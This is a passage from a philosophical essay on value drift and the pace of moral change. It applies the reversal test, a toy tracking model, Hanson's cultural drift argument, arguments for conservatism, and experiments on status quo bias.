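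Someone who judges the future entirely by present values is in this position. They would put the ideal exactly where we are now on the map, so a random step would raise the figure from 0 to 9, and there would be no guided step to take. They should welcome a freeze, if one were possible. If they do, their view is consistent, and the reversal test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

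People who want to freeze today's values may still be wrong. People in 1850 who judged by the values of 1850 would have wanted to freeze those. Someone who wants a freeze today can say without contradiction that a freeze in 1850 would have been terrible, because they are judging both by today's values. But they need a reason to use today's values. If the reason is that today's values are better than those of 1850, they should explain why no further improvement is likely. If the reason is simply that these values are theirs, they might appeal to Nebel, who argues that a bias towards existing things of value can be rational. That argument would support keeping only the values worth keeping, and a freeze would keep all of them.

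The test can still be applied to extent by measuring change from where values will end up if nobody intervenes. Suppose values in the year 2200 are expected to be 20 units from today's, and Ruth objects to a technology that would make it 25. The opposite change would make it 15. If she would welcome that, she is consistent. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why 20 is better than either. Anyone who defends the ordinary amount of drift but objects to more faces the same question, but people who want no drift at all do not.

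Distance also depends on how broadly we describe a value. In Lantz's account, Hanson imagines someone who doesn't mind if a particular song disappears as long as people still like hip hop. Someone might also accept losing hip hop as long as people still like music, or losing music as long as people still enjoy something that is complex and takes skill. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, told him that she wouldn't mind if the foods she enjoyed changed, but wouldn't want to lose the underlying value of having food she liked.

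So two people might both say that values should stay within 5 units of today's and mean very different things. One might be upset if a style of music disappeared, and the other only if people stopped enjoying anything. The second person could accept nearly all the change that Ruth has seen in her lifetime and still want a freeze.

### Direction

The test works well for the direction in which a single value changes. Suppose Ruth objects to people giving more moral weight to the interests of animals. If she wouldn't like them to give less either, she is saying that people now give animals about the right weight, and it is fair to ask for her reasons. She may have some, or she may find on reflection that she had simply got used to how people treat animals.

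The opposite change is less clear for a person's whole outlook. One possibility is to restore older values. This would be simple for length of life, the parameter that the President's Council on Bioethics discussed, because going back to an average of sixty years would only undo part of the past century's rise. But restoring the moral views of 1950 would undo many changes, and Ruth may think some were good and others bad.

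The map shows why Ruth might refuse both to return to her grandparents' values and to let values keep drifting. Suppose her grandparents' values were 10 units from the ideal, for a figure of 100. Values have since moved 2 units closer and 3 units sideways, so the figure is now 73. Restoring her grandparents' values would raise it to 100, and another random step would raise it to 82 on average. Ruth can reject both without thinking that current values are the best possible. But she should accept a change that kept the 2 units of progress and undid the sideways movement, which would lower the figure to 64.

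Not everyone minds older values so much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though not delighted, because they are not his own. He felt the same about most past human cultures. Mowshowitz is very worried about the values that AI might bring, but he wants values to stay within the range that humans have had, not necessarily close to today's.

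Some unguided change tends in a particular direction. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson suggests that wealth and peace may be returning people to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less work, religion and self-control. Suppose this moves values 2 units directly away from the ideal, so that the distance rises from 10 to 12 and its square from 100 to 144. A move of 2 units the other way would lower the square to 64. So people who object to a predictable trend should usually welcome a small move in the opposite direction. If they don't, they can't justify this by saying that they reject all random change, because this change has a direction. They would need another reason, such as the disruption that turning back would cause.

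### The double reversal test for drift

Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned town can be adapted to Ruth's view of pace in two versions. An outside factor speeds up value change in one and slows it down in the other.

In the first case, a new medium spreads moral arguments and fashions so quickly that opinion changes twice as fast. Ruth's country offsets this by requiring a second vote, some years later, on any law about a moral question. Opinion follows the law to some extent, so values go back to changing at their old pace. Forty years later, people lose interest in the medium. If the country keeps the second vote, values will change more slowly than they did before the medium appeared. Should it abolish the second vote?

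If Ruth would keep the second vote, she accepts a slower pace than the one she grew up with. Bostrom and Ord's reasoning then gives a strong case for introducing the second vote even if the medium never appears. If she would abolish it, she wants the old pace back.

In the second version, a treatment lets people live to 120. Fukuyama expects longer lives to slow social change, and The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* gives a further reason. To avoid overpopulation, people would need to have fewer children, so younger generations would replace older ones much more slowly. People who formed their moral views a century earlier would still be in power, which could delay the discovery of moral mistakes as serious as slavery. Ruth's country offsets the slowdown by limiting how long anyone can hold a senior post. Then the treatment stops working, and lives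 return to their old length. Should the country remove the limits, given that keeping them would make values change faster than they did before the treatment?

Here, leaving things alone leads to faster change, while in the story of the medium it leads to slower change. Taken together, Ruth's answers could form four patterns:

- She keeps the second vote and removes the limits on senior posts. She prefers slower change.
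- She abolishes the second vote and keeps the limits. She prefers faster change.
- She leaves both measures in place. She has accepted a slower pace in one story and a faster pace in the other, so she can't think that the old pace was especially good. She may not care much about pace, or she may just dislike intervening.
- She removes both measures. She has restored the old pace both times, even though she had to act to do it.

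The last pattern is like the height example, where people had a practical reason to keep the present level both times. Schooling, careers and laws may similarly suit a certain pace of moral change, which would give Ruth a reason to restore the old pace. But her answers would be the same if she restored it just because she was used to it. The double test shows only that she isn't simply favouring inaction.

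One way to tell the difference is to suppose that values had always been changing twice as fast before the medium or the treatment appeared. If Ruth would restore that pace too, she seems to favour whatever pace came first. If she would instead slow change to the pace she actually grew up with, she might have a reason for preferring it, though she might also just be used to it.

A fair version of the test would also use measures that affect only the pace. Ruth might keep limits on senior posts because they prevent corruption, and her choice would then not show what pace she prefers. These stories are already fairer than the one about the poisoned town in one respect, because Ruth's country can undo its measure by repealing a law, without injuring anyone.

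A measure that restores the old pace of change may also alter the mix of guided and random change. In the map example, suppose the medium doubles the random variance and leaves guided change alone, so that the figure rises from 73 to 82. The second vote then halves both kinds of change, which returns the random variance to 9 but shrinks the guided step from 2 units to 1. The figure becomes 9² + 9 = 90, which is worse than with the medium alone. Once the medium is gone, keeping the second vote would give 85.5, compared with 73 without it, so Ruth should abolish it.

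Now suppose the country had adopted a measure that halved only the random change. The figure would have stayed at 73 while the medium lasted and fallen to 68.5 afterwards, so Ruth should keep the measure. She could consistently give opposite answers about the two measures, because she cares about guided and random change separately, not about their total.

One more difficulty is specific to values. People's values go on changing during the forty years of the medium, so the people who decide whether to keep the second vote may not judge as Ruth would, and may even have come to like a different pace. To find out what Ruth prefers, we should ask her now about the whole story, rather than treat the verdict of the people at the end of it as hers.

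### Turning the test on those who accept drift

People who accept value drift may be biased towards the status quo as well, since values drift unless someone stops them. We can check by swapping the status quo and the alternative. The EA Forum entry on the reversal test describes a well-known example. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and asked whether we would plug in. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested also asking whether we would unplug if we found we were already in it.

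We can apply the test to value drift by imagining a world in which each generation naturally has the same ultimate values as the last. People there still learn new facts, invent things and change their minds about how best to get what they want. Then someone discovers a harmless way to make their ultimate values drift. Should they use it?

Suppose Daniel, who is relaxed about drift in our world, says no. He would then neither start drift where there is none nor stop it where it exists, which looks like a preference for whatever is already happening. It also fits Nesov's suspicion that people approve of drift because they think it is almost impossible to prevent. But Daniel may have a good reason for treating the two worlds differently. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson warns that controlling how humanity changes would require some form of global government, which would be very dangerous. The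 people in the stable world don't need a global government to keep their values, so Daniel could consistently leave both worlds alone.

Hanson's argument from fairness gives Daniel less support. Hanson told Grace that we should let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose for ourselves. This is a reason not to control them in our world, but in the stable world nobody is controlling them. Descendants there keep the old values because they share them, and making their values drift would be an imposition. The argument supports letting people change if they want to, but it doesn't show that changing would be good.

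Daniel might instead say that he would introduce some kinds of change. If he would introduce only guided change, he was never in favour of drift in general. He likes people to learn and reflect, and he should agree with Ruth that reducing random change would be an improvement.

He might also want some random change, because it lets people try things that nobody would have planned. This is a good reason if failures can be discarded. On the map, suppose a random step of 3 units is equally likely to go straight towards the ideal or straight away from it. If a society cannot undo the step, the average figure is 109. If it can go back whenever the step leads away from the ideal, the figure is either 49 or 100, with an average of 74.5, so random change followed by selection is much better than no change.

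So Daniel needs to say what does the selecting. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson says that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and that when one went badly wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. He thinks this has mostly stopped, because those cultures have merged into one dominant elite culture and because war, famine and disease now destroy so few cultures. He therefore thinks there is too much cultural drift, and wants either less drift or more selection. He isn't defending the present level of drift, though he admits that the remedies he can think of would require great sacrifices or be hard to carry out.

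Selection of this kind also favours cultures that survive and spread, which may not be the ones whose values people would endorse on reflection. For example, a cruel society might conquer a kind one. Daniel can use this argument only if he thinks survival is a good enough guide to better values, or if he values survival itself.

### What each answer commits a person to

The table lists the main possible answers. Several are compatible, since a person can have one view about pace and another about direction.

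| Answer | What it commits the person to | What they still need to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster change would be bad and slightly slower change would be good | The old pace was already too fast | Why it is worth waiting longer for changes they approve of |
| Any change in ultimate values would be bad, so a freeze would be good | Present values are the right standard for judging the future | Why these values and not those of 1850, and why no improvement is likely |
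| A fourfold speed-up and a freeze would both be bad | The best pace lies somewhere between the two | Very little, because the range is so wide |
| Slightly faster and slightly slower change would both be bad | The old pace is very close to the best one, or changing it is costly | What makes that pace best, or what the cost is; without an answer, status quo bias is a reasonable suspicion |
| More guided change and less unguided change would be good | Faster change is welcome if enough of it is guided | How to tell the two kinds apart in practice |
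| Random change would be bad in every direction | Less random change would be better, though present values may be far from ideal | Why the change in question is random and not a predictable trend |
| A particular trend would be bad and so would reversing it | Present values are about right on that point, or turning back is costly | Why they are right, or what the cost is |
| The old pace is worth restoring in both double reversal stories | That pace is worth some effort to keep | Whether they would restore a different pace if it had come first |
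| Drift is acceptable here, and worth introducing in a stable world | Drift has benefits of its own | What separates good changes from bad ones |
| Drift is acceptable here, but not worth introducing in a stable world | Stopping drift costs more than it is worth, or drift is acceptable only because it is already happening | What the cost of stopping it would be |

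## Arguments for a preferred pace of moral change

Ruth rejects both slightly faster and slightly slower moral change. She might argue that changing too slowly would leave a society with its old moral mistakes and that changing too quickly would lead it to make new ones.

### A tracking model

A simple model, invented here as an illustration, shows how much this answer helps her. Suppose a society's values are a point on a line. The right answer for that society's circumstances is another point, which shifts by *v* each period as people invent things and run into new problems. People have only a noisy signal of the right answer, made up of the arguments, protests and experience of their time. The signal equals the right answer plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Each period, people move their values a fraction *k* of the way towards the signal.

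If *k* is small, values fall behind. The average gap settles at *v*/*k*, because at that distance the ground people make up each period equals the ground they lose. If *k* is large, values jump about with the errors. Each period people keep a share 1 − *k* of their old random error and take on *k* times a new one, so the variance *S* of the random part settles where

*S* = (1 − *k*)²*S* + *k*²σ², which gives *S* = *k*σ² / (2 − *k*)

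The long-run average squared error is the square of the gap plus this variance:

*v*²/*k*² + *k*σ²/(2 − *k*)

With *v* at 0.1 and σ at 1, the results are:

| *k* | Error from falling behind | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.053 | 1.053 |
| 0.31 | 0.104 | 0.183 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A society that barely responds to new arguments does about as badly as one that believes every argument it hears, and a society in between does much better than either. So Ruth can reject both faster and slower change without contradicting herself, and she doesn't have to think that present values are right.

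But she still has to show that her own society is near the best *k*, which depends on the ratio of *v* to σ. If the right answer shifts by 0.01 each period, the best *k* is about 0.07, and if it shifts by 0.3, about 0.57. Nobody has measured *v* or σ for morality. Even at a *k* of 0.31, small changes would hardly matter, as on the map: raising or lowering *k* by 10% would leave the error at about 0.29.

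The pace that Ruth remembers is also a poor guide to *k*. In the long run, values move by *v* per period on average whatever *k* is, because they move at the same average speed as the right answer and *k* affects only how far behind it they are on average. With *k* at 0.31, the average step is 0.1, but the random part of a typical step is about 0.34. If the errors follow a bell curve, values go backwards in nearly two periods out of five. Someone who has lived through only a few periods could easily mistake random variation for the normal pace.

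Ruth might object that the right answer about ultimate values never changes. Then *v* is zero, and the best plan is to change quickly at first and more slowly later. People should move all the way to the first signal, half of the way to the second, a third of the way to the third, and so on, which keeps their values at the average of all the signals so far. If the errors are independent, the squared error after 100 periods is a hundredth of σ². Someone who believes in fixed moral truths therefore has a reason to prefer change that slows as experience accumulates over change at a steady pace.

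### Hanson's cultural drift argument

Hanson thinks values now change faster than anyone can check them. In *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, he points out that people can try a new way to fish or build a hut and soon see how well it works. Norms about family, work or death take much longer to test, since a whole community has to live by them. He compares culture to driving and says people see the road ahead mostly by watching which of many different cultures thrive and which fail.

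The many separate peasant cultures of three hundred years ago had more time to adapt. According to *Our Big Oops*, the human population at that time doubled roughly every thousand years, whereas the world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. People admire activists who push for large changes in norms, mostly for reasons that have little to do with whether a culture will last. Hanson infers that norms have been drifting away from those that would keep a culture going, and he treats falling fertility as the clearest sign.

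Hanson draws part of his evidence from companies. He told The Jim Rutt Show that most innovation in industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones, with much less from firms improving themselves. Managers can fire almost anyone and stand to make a fortune by fixing a firm's culture, yet the culture usually decays anyway. Rutt, who had run two corporate turnarounds, guessed that about a third of turnarounds succeed. If managers with so much power struggle to steer a few thousand people, Hanson sees little reason to expect a whole civilisation to steer itself well. He grants that large cultures may work differently from firms. He also admits he has little confidence either way about any single change in values, but he fears the combined effect of a thousand unchecked changes.

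He passes the reversal test on pace because he would welcome slower change. On the podcast he said that conservatives have had a point, and he described a moderate policy of keeping change slow enough for people to check, for example by trying new norms on a small scale first. A more extreme policy would be to return to the values of somewhere like England in 1700.

Hanson's preferred remedies mostly do not address the pace of moral change. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists eight, including slowing growth so that the economy doubles only every two hundred years, a norm of treating cultural activists as villains, and a return to the values of successful cultures before 1700. Hanson ends by suggesting that people might concentrate on two others, both of which would restore selection or variety. One would let markets run more of life, including marriage and law, and the other would split the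 world into dozens of insular cultures that still trade.

The tracking model helps explain this preference. If we treat selection as the signal, weaker selection means more noise, which lowers the best *k*. But Hanson also says circumstances change faster now, which raises it. Suppose *v* has tripled to 0.3 and σ has doubled to 2. The best *k* then rises to about 0.39, but even at that value the error is 1.56, up from 0.29. Becoming less responsive would increase the error, whereas restoring the old signal could reduce it to about 0.68. However, many of the changes Hanson dislikes are extra random movement rather than responses to a signal, and a society would do better with less of that movement whatever its *k*.

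### Is selection really too weak?

Many of Hanson's critics think he should look for selection among ideas rather than among societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that natural selection can act on anything that gives rise to things resembling it, so ideas can compete even if no society dies. A commenter under *Our Big Oops* gives the example of slavery, which lost acceptance even though most of the people who had accepted it did not die out. If ideas can succeed or fail within a decade, selection may be much faster than Hanson supposes.

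This is a good objection to the claim that selection has nearly stopped, but fast selection may favour the wrong things. An idea can spread because it flatters people or makes them angry, even if it is ruinous to live by. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that modern technology has intensified selection, but for proxies, simple measures that stand in for what people want. Tan thinks this makes the world more uniform and formulaic, with less of the variety that long-term adaptation needs. Tan and Hanson disagree about how strong selection is, but both worry about lost variety, and fiercer competition among ideas would not ease that worry for either of them.

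Another commenter doubts that variety is still falling, because communities on different websites now seem to differ more from each other than English-speaking countries do. The reply is that people in those communities still live under the same laws, which limits how differently they can marry, work or raise children.

Hanson's forecast of decline is also open to doubt. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop, after which insular and fertile groups such as the Amish would become dominant. The Amish have doubled about every twenty years, and at that rate 400,000 people would become 400 million in two centuries. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, largely accepts that modern culture is maladapted but questions whether a smaller population would innovate much less. It cites the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks that universities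 and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics, though he concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why it would be a problem even if the forecast were right, since a culture that dies out and gives way to a more fertile one is an example of selection working. Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that its successors would throw away, so we have reason to prevent this, just as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent its fall.

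That reply changes the argument considerably. The Amish might last very well, so if Hanson's complaint is that they would discard things worth keeping, survival is only a means and he needs a separate account of what is worth keeping. Ruth could accept every step of his argument about selection and still welcome a change that made her society a little less likely to survive but much less cruel. The argument gives her a reason to want fewer unchecked changes, and so probably a slower pace than today's, only if survival matters enough to her.

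### Keeping what is valuable

Ruth may be thinking of things she loves that faster change would destroy, rather than of errors or survival. Nebel borrows from Cohen (2011) the principle that favours existing valuable things over better replacements. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen gives three grounds for it: people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, they can value it because of its special relation to them, and there are some things we should simply accept as given. Cohen discusses the third more briefly.

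Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. The new children do not make up for the loss, and would not even if they were slightly better. Similarly, someone who would swap a great painting for a marginally better one seems to care about how much beauty there is rather than about the painting itself.

Nebel uses this principle to defend people who reject a change in both directions. Either change might damage something valuable that already exists, such as a way of life, and this is a reason against both changes that doesn't apply to staying put. The principle also implies that losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally good one, a judgment that critics of status quo bias usually treat as a mistake. But Nebel says this defense is only partial, since the benefits of a change can still outweigh the reason to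 keep what we have.

Philosophers disagree about whether Cohen's principle is true. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's own examples fit ordinary theories of value equally well, and proposes a better test that compares two histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed today, and in the other, it comes into existence today and lasts forever. The thing exists for an unlimited time in both, so anyone who still prefers the second history has some reason to accept Cohen's principle.

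Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, doubts that this preference is strong enough to explain an attitude that Cohen thought every sane person shares. Quigley explains the attitude by attachment instead. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, breaking those attachments hurts, and someone who is always looking for something better is unlikely to be content. For example, someone ready to exchange their husband for a similar man with a better temper would not love him very well.

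Nebel would resist part of this defence. He discusses Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter, and trains herself to prefer painting so that she won't be miserable. This benefit gives her a reason to want the preference, but it doesn't show that a painter's life is better for her than a dancer's. Similarly, Ruth may be happier for having accepted the pace of change she knew, but her contentment is no evidence that the pace was right.

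If faster moral change destroys more valuable things each year, then by Cohen's principle Ruth should welcome a slower pace, unless she cherishes the current pace itself, which would be odd. She cannot use the principle to calculate how much slower the pace should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen telling readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others.

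Quigley's version comes closer to setting a limit. Quigley thinks the pull of a lost thing fades gradually, which explains why people want to restore something destroyed last year more than something destroyed centuries ago. If attachments are what matter, a change spread over several generations may hurt few people, because most of those who loved the old ways will have died by the time those ways are gone. The same change within fifteen years would hurt nearly all of them. This supports an upper limit on pace that depends on how long people live and how quickly they form new attachments, but it gives Ruth no reason to object to a pace below that limit.

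### From valuable things to values

Even if people should preserve valuable things, it doesn't follow that they should preserve their present values. But a reason to preserve a valuable thing can also be a reason to preserve a value. Suppose Ruth's town has rung its church bells by hand for four hundred years. The ringing is a valuable thing, and caring about it is a value. If Ruth's grandchildren stop caring, nobody will ring the bells, so her reason to keep the ringing going is also a reason to pass on her love of it.

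But suppose the ringers have always believed that only men should ring, and there are no longer enough men who want to. The town can save the ringing only if it gives up that belief. In this case, the reason to keep a valuable thing is also a reason to change a value, and to change it quite quickly, before the last of the ringers retires.

Nebel counts practices and traditions among the things that can deserve preservation, and suggests that we may have some reason to accept our own values as given, though people can take this too far. A tradition of hospitality to strangers might be worth keeping for its own sake, but the men-only rule is not, and Nebel makes clear that the principle doesn't support keeping an injustice. Before Ruth can use the principle, she has to sort the good values from the bad ones, and she can't do that by pointing out that they all exist now.

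The philosopher Samuel Scheffler draws a closer link, claiming that there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing something and wanting it preserved (quoted in Cholbi 2015, *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*). If he is right, Ruth can't sincerely value honesty and be indifferent to whether it survives her.

Cholbi objects that someone can value childhood without wanting to remain a child forever. The reverse claim, that anyone who wants to preserve a thing must value it in some way, seems safer to Cholbi. Scheffler could answer that people who value childhood do want there to be children in the future. Even so, they want to preserve childhood itself, and their own attitude to it matters mainly because it helps them do that.

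Scheffler also argues that people can't be attached to things that don't yet exist in the way they are to things they know. He thinks this makes some bias towards existing things reasonable, but it should also make Ruth cautious. Her grandchildren may love ideals that nobody has thought of yet, and she can't be attached to those ideals now. She will therefore tend to notice what would be lost in a change more than what would be gained, whether the change is slow or fast.

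Scheffler expects people to go on developing new ways of living and new things to value, and he doesn't want the future to be a copy of the present. In Cholbi's account, he hopes the future will be "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Cholbi suggests that it might be enough for future values to descend from ours. The values of Ruth's great-grandchildren would descend from hers at almost any pace of change, so Scheffler's view gives her a reason to fear a sudden break but very little reason to prefer sixty years to fifty.

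### The cost of disagreement between generations

People of different ages share laws, schools and homes, so a rapid moral transition can be hard on some of them even when every change is an improvement. A man who chose his career and brought up his children by one set of norms may find that his neighbours now judge him by another. Nebel accepts transition costs as one reason to prefer the status quo.

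A simple calculation shows what they imply about pace. Suppose people form their moral views at 20 and keep them for life, and that opinion among 20-year-olds moves steadily from one view to another, a total distance of 1. The calculation adds up the yearly gaps between 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds over all the years.

If the shift takes 60 years, the gap grows for 50 years until it reaches five sixths, stays there for 10 years and closes over the next 50. Summed over those years, the gap is 50. If the shift takes 15 years, the gap reaches 1 in 15 years, stays there for 35 and closes over the next 15, and the sum is again 50. Faster change makes the disagreement more intense but ends it sooner.

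The pace matters if a wide gap does disproportionately more harm than a narrow one, as it might if families can live with small differences but break apart over large ones. If harm is measured by the square of the gap, the slower shift does about 30 units of harm and the faster one 45. A shift lasting 66 years would do about 28, so this argument supports a pace slower than the one Ruth knew, and she cannot use it to reject slower change.

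A slower shift also delays the benefits of the new view. If those benefits arrive as 20-year-olds adopt it, taking 60 years instead of 15 delays them by 22.5 years on average. In return, the slower shift saves about 15 units of friction. It is better only if a year of complete disagreement between the old and the young does at least one and a half times as much harm as a year of the completed reform does good. This might be true of a change in how people address their elders. It is hard to believe about caning, because teachers go on hitting children during the delay. Weighing friction against delay can therefore favour a slow pace for some changes and a fast one for others.

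The calculation also exaggerates the friction, because adults do change their minds. Ruth came to accept most of what changed in her lifetime. Rutt suggested to Hanson that humans may be poorly suited to cultural change above a certain rate, and Hanson agreed that this was possible. If so, that rate is another upper limit, and Rutt suspects that we have already exceeded it.

One kind of transition cost favours today's pace of moral change in particular, because schools, careers and laws may have adapted to it. But a small change in pace should require only small adjustments. The pace has also varied so much over the past few centuries that institutions can hardly have adapted to any one pace.

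Nebel's story of the traffic genie can separate these harms from a simple preference for the present. The genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents and no new signs to pay for, and every driver would vividly remember having always driven that way. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. Suppose a similar genie offered Ruth faster moral change without family quarrels or ruined plans. If she would accept, she was objecting to the harms of the transition, but if she would still refuse, she needs another reason.

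Nebel also accepts uncertainty and the effort of deliberation as reasons for leaving things alone. He cycles the same route each time because working out the best one isn't worth the effort. A town that reconsidered every moral question each year would have little time for anything else. This counts against a very fast pace, but people who review their norms every twenty years could easily review them every eighteen. Ruth might also fear that trying to adjust the pace would backfire, which would give her a reason to leave it alone but wouldn't show that it is the best one. The risk of irreversible changes is a further reason for care, though it applies to some changes far more than to others.

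### Reflective endorsement

Ruth's most promising reply is still that she wants more guided change and less unguided change. Her standard for the direction of change is then whether the people who held the earlier values would endorse it on reflection. If a change meets that standard, its speed is a drawback only because of side effects such as family quarrels. A change that fails the standard would still be a mistake if it happened more slowly.

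Reflection takes time, so someone who values it has reason to want slower change when people have not yet thought the change through. But reflection also makes the signal clearer, and in the tracking model a clearer signal makes a quicker response better. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the best *k* from 0.31 to about 0.46. A society that was unusually good at moral argument would therefore have reason to act on its conclusions sooner than others.

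Nebel raises a difficulty for any standard of this kind. Economists have found status quo bias even in people who seemed to have all the relevant information, so learning more may not remove it. We could require people to reflect without knowing which values they currently hold, but that would assume that the status quo is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. If the bias survives reflection, a thoughtful person from 1850 and one from today might each study all the arguments and still endorse the values they started with. The first would then consider every change since 1850 unguided, and the second would consider reversing those changes unguided.

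Nebel doubts that it makes sense to take the view from nowhere and ignore everyone's starting point, though this might seem fairer. He asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher, and thinks his actual love of philosophy may properly affect the answer. If so, the earlier generation has some right to judge by its own values, but so does the later one. Nebel thinks a disabled person may reasonably value a life she would have viewed quite differently before she became disabled, because it now includes her projects and friendships.

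Neither generation's approval is always trustworthy. Nebel discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who has learned to prefer her situation because she sees no way out of it. Her preference gives no support to her domination, Nebel explains, because she has reasons to want something better, whether or not she recognises them. The same could be true of a whole generation that grew up with an injustice. Ruth can deal with such cases only by admitting that some values are better than others for reasons that don't depend on anyone's endorsement. Reflection would then be a good but fallible way to find those reasons.

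Hanson distrusts reflection for a different reason. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt argued that accepting homosexuality follows from an older belief in human equality. Hanson replied that this is how people talk from inside a culture, and asked what happens when they do it repeatedly. He argued that past selection tested the old practices but not the new ones people derive from their deeper values, so a society that adopts the new ones is moving into unknown territory, however persuasive the reasoning. He is less worried when people apply a deep value to a new situation, as when they reason from not wanting to die to not using nuclear weapons, because this doesn't overturn a practice that survived selection.

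This is a fair warning about side effects that argument alone won't reveal, and small trials would help with those. It is a much weaker defence of the old practice. Societies that persecuted gay people survived, but they also survived with poor sanitation, so their survival doesn't show that persecution helped. Even if it had helped, that wouldn't make it right. Ruth can accept Hanson's advice to test new norms where possible and still hold that the people who thought about persecution and gave it up were correct, so she would have had no reason to want them to take longer.

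## Experiments on the preference for what already exists

Suppose Ruth rejects both a slightly faster and a slightly slower pace of moral change and gives no reason. The earlier calculation about Martin assumed a 0.5 chance of bias at the start. Experiments can't supply the true probability for moral change, but they measure how often people choose something because it is already in place. Bostrom and Ord thought emotional attachment could not easily explain the results of two of them, a set of choices on paper and a survey of electricity customers. They admitted that bias is hard to prove and that any single study is easy to explain in other ways.

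### Choices on paper

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, some students imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments. Others imagined inheriting a portfolio that was already largely in one of the four and would cost almost nothing to change. Among students who inherited money, 32 percent chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 percent when the inherited portfolio was already mostly in those bonds, and 21 percent when it was mostly in another investment.

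The effect was not always this clear. Out of 54 comparisons between an option as the status quo and the same option as a rival to it, 31 passed a fairly lenient test of statistical significance. Pooling all the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that

share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it with no status quo

So if half of people would otherwise choose an option, about 59 percent choose it when it is labeled the status quo. If nobody rejects the option because of the label, only about one in seven of those who choose it do so because of the label.

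The proportion is much higher for unpopular options. Suppose only 5 percent of people would pick Ruth's exact pace if they weren't told it was the current one. By the same formula, about 21 percent would pick it if they were told, and roughly three quarters of them would do so because it was the current pace. Nobody knows whether a formula based on business students' choices of investments and car colours applies to moral change.

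Another question is closer to Ruth's case because its answers lay along a scale. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide a limited supply between a town and its farmers. They all saw the same figures for what each side needed, but different figures for how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. The average award to the town was 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, 183,000 when it was 200,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Raising the earlier figure by 200,000 therefore raised the award by 47,000, or about a quarter as much. Some students may have followed the earlier figure because they reasonably assumed that the previous commissioner had relevant knowledge.

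People can also become attached to a status quo they created themselves. When a two-part question about leasing aircraft began with a bad economic forecast, 43 percent of students chose the larger fleet. Among students who had already chosen a fleet for a good year, 57 percent chose the larger one under the same bad forecast, even though switching was free. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the exact gap means little, but the pattern resembles a preference for whichever pace of change came first.

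When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the results, most students readily accepted that the group had shown a bias but were slightly sceptical that they had shown it themselves. Ruth's sincere belief that she isn't biased is therefore weak evidence that she isn't.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online. They had reason to check, because they estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They measured the gap between two percentages with Cohen's *h*, on which 0.5 counts as a medium effect, equivalent to a rise from 25 to 49 percent.

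The bias appeared again in three of the four questions, which did not include the water question. In the second group, presenting an option as the status quo rather than as an alternative to it had an effect of at least 0.46 for every way of dividing a road-safety budget. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 for job offers and from 0.16 to 0.47 for investments. The choice of a car's colour showed little sign of bias, although the original study had found it for every option.

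Xiao and colleagues suggest that people already know which colours they like, whereas few have firm views about safety budgets. They could not test this explanation, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser had also found less bias where people had stronger preferences. If the same holds for morality, the label should matter little when someone asks Ruth about caning, which she has thought about for years, and more when someone asks how many years a typical moral change should take.

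### Keeping what one has

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply. Their survey covered two groups of Californian customers, one of which had far fewer power cuts than the other. Each customer ranked six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was the service they already had. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, give the results:

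| Group | Preferred their own service | Preferred the other group's service | Price of the other group's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7% | 30% lower |
| Unreliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8% | 30% higher |

The two groups differed little in income or electricity use, so it is hard to believe that each happened to have the service that suited it. But the customers with frequent power cuts may have learned to live with them. Kahneman and colleagues concede that some may even have come to like dinner by candlelight. A household that has bought lamps and a camping stove also has good reason not to pay more for a steadier supply. Ruth's society may likewise have adapted to its pace of moral change, and a survey that only compared societies with different paces couldn't distinguish adaptation from bias.

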